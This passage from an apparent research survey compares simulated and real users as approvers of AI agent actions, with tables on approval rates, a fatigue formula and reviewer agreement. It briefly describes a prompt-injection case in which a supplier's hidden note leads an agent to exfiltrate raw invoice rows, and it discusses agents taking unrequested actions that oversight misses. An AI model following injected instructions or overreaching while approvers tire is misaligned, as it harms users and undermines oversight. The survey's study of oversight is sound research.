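| Share of the customer's messages | People | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Polite (Zhou, Sun and colleagues) | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Short (Zhou, Sun and colleagues) | 29.0% | 1.0% |
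| Expressing uncertainty (Zhou, Sun and colleagues) | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach (Zhou, Sun and colleagues) | 8.4% | 19.1% |
| Polite (Seshadri and colleagues) | 19.9% | 39.2% |
| Asking a question (Seshadri and colleagues) | 9.8% | 18.8% |

The first four rows are for GPT-4o, one of the 31 simulators. Simulators also tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, while a person might write only that they needed help with a return. When something went wrong, people were more likely to blame the agent, while simulators politely suggested another way. This last finding is rough because Zhou, Sun and colleagues searched for certain words in all messages, including those that did not follow a mistake.

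The agent completed more tasks with most simulated customers than with real people. Its completion rate was 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with customers simulated by general-purpose models. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and prompting one simulator to behave more like the people in the study made it less realistic overall.

Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users led them to underestimate the agent's success with real people on some tasks and overestimate it on others. The agent succeeded with American users 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed in all five simulated runs, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five. Part of this pattern could be chance, since the researchers grouped tasks by only five simulated runs, and an agent that failed all five through bad luck would tend to do better on the same task with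 any user.

A single simulator also hides differences between people. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated results were less accurate for the second group. The researchers also examined 45 failed conversations with real people and 45 with simulated users. They attributed 62% of the failures to the user in the conversations with real people, compared with 40% in the simulated ones.

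### Copies of particular people

A simulated user can also imitate a specific person. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus. They then gave a model each person's background, habits and personality, and had this "digital twin" do the same shopping.

The simulated twins matched people well on whether to buy something, but everyone in the study bought something, so a model that always bought would have matched them perfectly. A person and their twin chose the same product in only 1.3% of cases. The twins also clicked on more recommendations than people did. Their written comments were almost all positive, while people complained about unsuitable suggestions and too few options.

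In *SWE-WhatIf (2026)*, users of coding agents judged simulations of themselves. Some found that the simulation wrote more formally or at greater length than they would have. Some also said that it kept insisting on a request they would have dropped, so simulated users are not more compliant than real ones in every respect.

Models also rate agents differently from people, usually more favourably. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.1 gave the agent higher ratings than people did for human-likeness and willingness to use it again, but was slightly stricter in judging whether the agent had completed the task. The digital twins reported less satisfaction with the product they had chosen than the people they imitated did.

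### What this means for approval

All these studies compare people and models as conversation partners. None had them approve risky actions, so the findings do not show whether a simulated approver would be too lenient or too strict. A model that rarely objects might allow too much. But it can also compare every request with the original task, however many there are, so it might refuse things that a busy person would allow.

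In the customer-service study's one result about accepting finished work, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check to be successful. Some of these people were probably right, because the check accepts only one final state of the database and later audits found mistakes in the benchmark. If the check were always right, people would have caught only about 29% of the failures.

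Perhaps no study has yet given the same approval requests to people and to models told to act like them. The closest comparisons involve Anthropic's automatic reviewer, which blocked far more dangerous commands than paid testers did, and the model that screened requests in Yan's experiment. Both models were supposed to catch problems, so we can learn little from their results about how well a model can reproduce people's mistakes.

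The data-sharing model by Wu, Yang and colleagues was designed to predict what each person would allow, but it could learn from people's earlier answers. A simulated user in an agent evaluation usually has no earlier answers to draw on.

### People's answers depend on what they see

A realistic simulated approver would also have to respond to the design of the prompt as people do. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look harmless unless the approver knows what the agent did earlier. For example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor, an approved recipient.

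The researchers divided 80 unpaid volunteers into four groups of 20. Each person answered 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
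| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People who saw the full log still approved about a third of the unsafe requests, even though the evidence was on the screen. Organising the same facts around the consequence of the request may have reduced unsafe approvals. The adjusted estimate was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, but the range ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

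Many simulated users receive the task and the whole conversation as text, so they are a poor substitute for someone who sees only a short description. Researchers could test a simulated approver by giving it these four displays and checking whether its mistakes follow the same pattern as real people's.

### Approvers that follow a fixed rule

Some evaluations use an even simpler approver. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, every agent that stops to ask receives the reply "Yes, go ahead with that action." *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) runs each checkpoint once with a scripted approval and once with a scripted rejection. Both methods suit their purpose of testing what the agent does after it gets an answer, but they cannot show whether a person would have given the right answer.

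Proactivity-Gym, a test environment in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), uses a more elaborate approver, a fixed program that approves, declines or postpones each request based on the requested actions, the time of day, the simulated user's character and earlier decisions. A language model only puts the decision into words. Unlike in many tests, the simulated user can be asleep or busy. A persuasive explanation from the agent might sway a real person, but it cannot change the program's decision.

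Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) drew the approver's answers at random in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*. Their simulated robot needed permission for risky actions near people, and the safety system blocked every such action that lacked it. This shows that the robot could not ignore a refusal, but the researchers state that they did not test human judgement. A random approver is just as likely to refuse a safe action as a dangerous one, so the 100% blocking rate does not measure how often a person would catch dangerous actions.

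### A formula for fatigue

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, wrote a formula for an approver who gets tired. After ℓ requests, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

where *C* is the number of requests the person can handle before getting tired. If *C* is 25, the person catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, half of those at the 50th request and 20% from the 65th onward.

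Turan applied the formula to 125 actions by coding agents. A model gave each action a risk score, and only those above a chosen threshold went to the simulated person. Sending too few meant that dangerous actions ran without review, while sending too many wore the person out:

| Requests before fatigue (*C*) | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the person saw everything |
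|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this simulation, asking about every action was less safe than asking about only some. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The fatigue formula leaves out rest, although in earlier research people's attention to security warnings partly recovered between days. It also treats trivial requests as being as tiring as difficult ones.

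The assumption that a fresh person catches everything is further from the evidence. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session. If people started at 17% and then tired at the same relative rate as in the formula, the best share of actions to send them would stay the same, because every catch rate would shrink by the same factor. But in the last row of the table, the person would catch only 17% of 78%, or about 13% of all dangerous actions, so about 87% would get through instead of the 22% the formula gives.

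### Do approvers agree on what is risky?

Simulating an approver or measuring a catch rate requires a standard for which actions should be refused. Turan labelled the 125 actions as safe, needing approval or forbidden, then measured how well three language models, told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, agreed on those labels. The abstract calls these models "reviewers", which could suggest people.

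Turan measured agreement with kappa (κ), which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three models had a κ of 0.52, which Turan calls moderate. With three labels, chance agreement is at least one third, so pairs of models gave the same label at least 68% of the time on average.

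The score depends heavily on the chosen characters and actions. The pragmatic model labeled 87 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious one. Turan also deliberately included many borderline cases. Three models with similar instructions would probably have agreed more.

Yan's data allow a rough calculation for real people. Among those who had to approve every action, two people picked at random would give the same answer about an unrequested action 58.8% of the time on average. Chance agreement, based on how often the group approved these actions, is 51.9%. This gives

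κ = (0.588 − 0.519) / (1 − 0.519) ≈ 0.14.

People barely agreed about which of the seven unrequested actions to allow. Agreement was higher across all 18 actions (κ of at least about 0.41) because almost everyone approved the necessary ones. Decisions about what to allow also reflect personal preferences, so they don't directly measure agreement about risk.

People agree much more on factual questions. When three people labelled 120 software tools for Yan, their agreement was κ = 0.89 on whether a tool handled sensitive data and whether it affected anything beyond the user's own environment. Even when a simulated approver has clear facts about an action, there may be no single correct answer to whether the user would want it.

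### One day with different approvers

The simulated day in Yan's experiment, with its seven unrequested and 11 necessary actions, shows how much the choice of approver matters. People who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of the overreach, or about 2.8 actions each:

| Approver | Unrequested actions allowed (of 7) | Necessary actions refused (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 7 | 0 |
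| Tosses a coin | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Always follows the task | 0 | 0 |
| Average person in the experiment | 2.8 | 0.6 |

A simulated approver that decided by coin toss would let through only slightly more overreach than people did, but it would make the agent almost useless. One that always followed the task would make the permission system look perfect. The airport call accounts for about 0.9 of the 2.8 actions that people allowed, and many of those people may have been happy with the call.

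A simulated approver who always follows the task would also hide the differences between permission systems. It would block all seven unrequested actions whether it saw every request or only those a model had flagged. The same would be true of standing rules if every rule were "ask me first", but the real people with standing rules blocked the least overreach.
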